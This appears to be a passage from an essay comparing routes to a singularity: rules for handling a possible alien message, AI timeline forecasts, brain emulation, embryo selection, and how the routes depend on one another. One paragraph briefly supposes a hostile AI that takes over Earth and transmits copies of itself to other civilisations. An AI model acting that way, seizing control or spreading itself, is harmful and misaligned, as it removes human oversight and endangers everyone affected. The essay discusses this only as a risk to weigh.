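The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated 1 June, keeps that restriction but otherwise favours openness. Discoverers should first check a signal with other observatories, and needn't announce it while they do so. After confirming it, they should promptly tell the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General. Their report should include the data and "any detected information content", and they should store all of this in at least two places where other scientists can access it.

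The declaration has no explicit rule about running code from a message. It mentions "precautionary protocols" for protecting the evidence but doesn't describe them. If a signal contained a program, scientists who followed the declaration would publish it, and anyone with a computer could then try to run it.

Turchin proposes nearly the opposite rules. A small group would keep the signal's exact position secret, store the message on computers without an internet connection and not publish it in full. Nobody would follow its instructions or run its programs. If the message proved dangerous, governments would ban people from downloading it and would jam the signal with a satellite. He would rather postpone deliberate searches until people have their own powerful AI, or at least concentrate the searches in one centre.

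Openness has clear advantages for most discoveries, because other astronomers can find mistakes and no single government gains sole control of what the aliens sent. A discovery would also be hard to keep secret, because the observatories that confirm the signal have to know where to point. A leak could start the race that Turchin fears, with each country suspecting that another had already run the program. Jamming might stop amateurs, who Turchin thinks could receive a strong signal with a dish 1 to 3 metres wide, but a rival state could put a receiver in space, far from the jammer.

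The academy could add a ban on running alien code to its declaration and still have scientists publish the signal's existence, the pictures and their analysis, while holding back anything that might be a program. The ban would be voluntary, like the rest of the declaration, and wouldn't bind governments or private groups with their own telescopes. Scientists would also have to recognise a program before they published it.

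The declaration doesn't cover messages that people send before they have detected anyone. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes one such message, which would tell other civilisations never to run code from Earth, in case a hostile AI takes over here and starts transmitting copies of itself. If that AI had to send ships at 90 per cent of the speed of light instead, a civilisation in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, would have about 280,000 years to prepare. A reader objects that the warning would help a civilisation only if it arrived in the couple of centuries between that civilisation's first radios and its own mastery of AI, so the chance of helping anyone is close to zero.

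## Which route would come first, and how the routes affect one another

Self-improving AI will probably come first, if any of the routes works. Forecasts for it range from 2027 to after 2050, partly because forecasters define its arrival differently. Human brain emulations and strongly enhanced adults are probably at least two decades away unless AI speeds up the work, and nobody can predict when contact with aliens might happen.

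### Dates for AI

The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, revised its forecast dates in April, August and November 2026. It uses three milestones. The first is an automated coder, which exists once a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The third is AI that beats top experts at virtually every task and so could automate all white-collar work.

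Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead brought their dates forward only slightly in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They also looked for alternatives to METR's time horizon, because nobody knows which horizon, if any, would correspond to an automated coder.

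The November change was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a superhuman researcher only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

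Their main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic now develops AI about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of this acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Their own model had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4 per cent. They then estimated the date in several ways.

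| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how independently Claude works | Late 2027 |
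| Extend researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

These methods agree more closely than their evidence justifies, because they draw on overlapping data, much of it from one company. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests. The forecast is also sensitive to small changes. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the model runs that also matched a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast date moved to after February.

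Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests mislead forecasters because they favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of the real research tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. His objection also applies to METR's finding, which relied on test scores too, but he had little data from Anthropic to check it against.

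In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a middle position. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

A survey from the spring gives much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of their tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times their cost. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. The median for superforecasters, people with a record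 of accurate predictions, is 2047. Combining the experts' figures gives an overall chance of AGI of roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050.

The definitions explain part of the gap. A runaway needs AI that is good at AI research, which could exist years before AI could replace lawyers and accountants at a reasonable price. But the definitions can't explain all of it. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, and that is a more demanding standard of ability than the panel's.

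The panel has probably been too cautious about the near term. In April and May its median expert expected the best 80 per cent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR reported 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The AI Futures forecasters have also erred, in both directions. During 2025 one of them moved the median date for expert-level AI from 2031 to 2035. A forecast that can move by several years after one report should have a wide margin of error.

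### Dates for the other routes

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or young fish within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about a billion dollars, and the first human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, and that either could cost ten times as much. His human estimate is for a generic brain, so copies of particular scientists would come later. A public programme in the United States has a slower schedule than his essay might suggest, aiming to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033.

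The timing of genetic enhancement depends more on how long children take to grow up than on the date of any discovery. Embryo selection is already available, but a child selected this way and born in 2026 will be 25 in 2051, with an advantage of a few IQ points. Iterated selection would probably take until the mid-2060s to produce its first researchers.

| Route | What counts as arrival | Date |
|---|---|---|
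| AI | A superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 without a deliberate slowdown (Lifland and colleagues) |
| AI | AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Whole brain emulation | A convincing generic human brain | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later (Schons) |
| Embryo selection | Selected children become researchers | About 2050 |
| Iterated embryo selection | Strongly enhanced adults begin research | Mid-2060s, if the laboratory work succeeds |
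| Brain implants | Healthy users invent more than anyone could before | No forecast |
| Contact with aliens | Astronomers find a message or artefact | No basis for a date |

We can't predict when contact with aliens would happen, because it doesn't depend on a project whose progress we can measure. If a civilisation 1,000 light-years away is going to reach us by radio this century, its message is already on its way. Better telescopes would only make us more likely to notice it.

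Past searches hardly narrow the answer. If astronomers have had the same chance of success every year since radio searches began in 1960, more than sixty years of failure make it unlikely that this chance exceeds about 5 per cent a year. A chance that high would allow a discovery within a couple of decades, but the failures are also compatible with there being nothing to find.

### How AI would change the other dates

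Schons doubts that AI will shorten his schedule by much, because emulation depends on dozens of steps in sequence, most of which involve handling tissue. Superintelligent AI, with billions of dollars to spend, could do better. It would make tracing neurons almost free and choose more informative experiments. But physical work would still take about a year:

1. Researchers need rules for how synapses change, and neurons grown in dishes for these experiments take one to three months to mature.
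2. They would then test the whole process on at least one mouse brain. Each attempt might take two months, and several would probably fail.
3. The human brain would need several weeks of chemical preparation as well as the scan itself.

If everything worked at the first attempt, this might take six months and $10 billion of equipment. More than twelve months seems more realistic, and even that may be optimistic. A one-year scan would need 16,000 fast microscopes, and a three-month scan 64,000. Nobody has built them yet, and the world now makes only a few hundred comparable microscopes a year.

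The date for emulation therefore depends on the date for AI. If superintelligence came in 2028, emulation could follow around 2030 instead of in the late 2040s. By then, emulation would no longer be a separate way to start a runaway. The 20,000 chips that one emulation needs could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current leading AI model, and later AI systems would presumably do most research better than emulations would. People might still want emulations for work that requires a human mind.

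AI would help the genetic route less. It could improve polygenic scores and perhaps work out how to grow eggs, but even if it did both in 2028, a child born the next year would not turn 20 until 2049.

### How brain research could hasten AI

Bostrom thinks research on brain emulation would probably lead to brain-inspired AI before it produced any emulation. He also expects a crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind to come before a faithful copy of a person.

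Critics argue that emulation research does more harm than good. They accept that a faithful emulation might be very useful, because it would be a capable mind with human values. But researchers will understand some parts of the brain long before others, and AI companies could use a partial model of how neurons learn. A project that got past the early stages but fell short of complete success would then make AI more powerful without producing a trustworthy emulation. Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, is already looking for the brain's "core algorithm".

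A project that needed many specialists for many years would be difficult to keep secret. Researchers might also be tempted to fill gaps in their knowledge by training parts of the model until it performed well, which would be easier than finding out what the human brain does. Each part trained this way would make the model more capable without making it more human.

How much brain emulation research would speed up AI depends on how much AI gains from neuroscience. The brain inspired neural networks, including the convolutional networks that recognise images, but most later methods owe little or nothing to neuroscience. By one rough estimate, neuroscience contributes 3 per cent of AI progress, and $100 million is about 7 per cent of the world's yearly spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying these gives about 0.2 per cent of a year's AI progress, so spending $100 million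 on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. Less favourable guesses give four days.

That estimate answers the critics only for small projects. They can reply that little has transferred so far because neuroscientists still understand so little, and that a project close to success would have far more to offer. Schons thinks $100 million could pay for emulating an insect or a young fish, which would leave researchers far from knowing the learning rules of a human brain. A programme costing tens of billions might uncover those rules, and the average for past neuroscience would then be a poor guide to how much would transfer.

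### Whether to push a slower route first

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares AI designed from scratch, brain-inspired AI and whole brain emulation. He follows Bostrom in ranking brain-inspired AI as the least safe, because it would be messier than a designed system, and so harder to align, but not close enough to a human brain to have compassion or other human values. He describes a J-curve in which safety first falls as AI becomes more like the brain, then rises steeply near a full copy.

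He concludes that emulation should come before AI designed from scratch. People could screen emulations using ordinary psychology, and one emulation would be unlikely to take over a world that already held seven billion human-level minds. If society chose clever and ethical people to emulate, their emulations could work on making designed AI safe. He admits that commercial competition might select for profitable workers instead.

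Bostrom's main objection, as Eth reports it, is that designed AI will eventually be more powerful than any emulation, so humanity will have to go through the transition to designed AI anyway, and developing emulations first would add a second transition. Suppose, for illustration, that moving to designed AI carries a 30 per cent risk of disaster and moving to emulations a 5 per cent risk. Developing emulations first would then lower the total risk only if the emulations cut the 30 per cent to below about 26 per cent. Eth thinks they would cut it by more than that, partly because they could think much faster than we do. Present hardware would limit them to about five times human speed, which weakens that part of his case.

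Eth recommends speeding up emulation only if doing so doesn't make brain-inspired AI more likely to arrive first. He therefore favours work on nanoscale probes, tiny devices that would record activity inside living brains. He thinks emulation needs them and brain-inspired AI may not, though they would help brain-inspired AI too.

Because AI is progressing so fast, the practical case for funding emulation now looks weak. Funding would probably help only if governments banned AI development and waited for emulations. Suppose emulation would then take twelve months, and the ban had a one-in-twelve chance of collapsing each month. Spending $100 million beforehand might save about nine days, which would raise the chance of finishing before the ban collapsed by less than one percentage point.

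Bostrom would rather enhance people first. This would bring superintelligence sooner, but he thinks having a more competent generation oversee the change would be worth some lost time. Faster research alone wouldn't make the result safer. If making AI safe would take 20 years and building it 15, researchers who worked twice as fast on both would need 10 and 7.5 years, and would still build it before they could make it safe. Enhancement helps if it improves judgement about which work to do and when to stop, or if it speeds up safety research more than the work of building AI.

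Waiting for strongly enhanced researchers would mean holding back AI for nearly forty years, whereas the pauses at AI companies in 2026 lasted weeks or months. Society could instead develop AI and human enhancement at the same time, in case AI progress is slow. Based on the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, there is about a 40 per cent chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2065. If it hasn't, people born through iterated selection could influence how it is built.

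### Do more routes make a singularity likelier?

Some people think a singularity is likely because there are many ways to reach one, and all of them would have to fail for it not to happen. If four routes were independent and each had a hypothetical 20 per cent chance of success, the chance of all four failing would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 per cent. There would be a 59 per cent chance that at least one succeeded.

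Now suppose that all four routes depend on the same condition, which has a 40 per cent chance of being met. If it is met, each route independently has a 50 per cent chance of success; otherwise all four fail. Each route still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁴), or 37.5 per cent. Adding more routes that depend on this condition could never raise that chance above 40 per cent.

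The routes that start on Earth depend on some of the same conditions. Eth points out that designed AI, brain-inspired AI and emulation all need powerful computers. Every route that works through better research also needs its gains in research ability to outpace the growing difficulty of the problems. A war or a lasting ban on dangerous research could stop several of these routes at once.

Failure on one route would therefore be evidence about the others. In the second example, learning that the first route had failed would lower the chance of success for each of the others from 20 to 12.5 per cent. The effect on the other routes would depend heavily on why the first one failed. If AI stalled because each improvement became too hard to find, emulated or enhanced researchers might meet the same obstacle. If governments stopped AI because it was too dangerous, the slower routes might gain time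 and money.

Contact with aliens is the most independent of the routes, since the aliens would have done their research without us. But an unlikely route adds little to the overall chance of a singularity, even when it is independent. If AI had a 50 per cent chance and three independent alternatives had 5 per cent each, again as an illustration, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 57 per cent. Most of that comes from AI, so someone who wants a better estimate should put most of their effort into the AI route.
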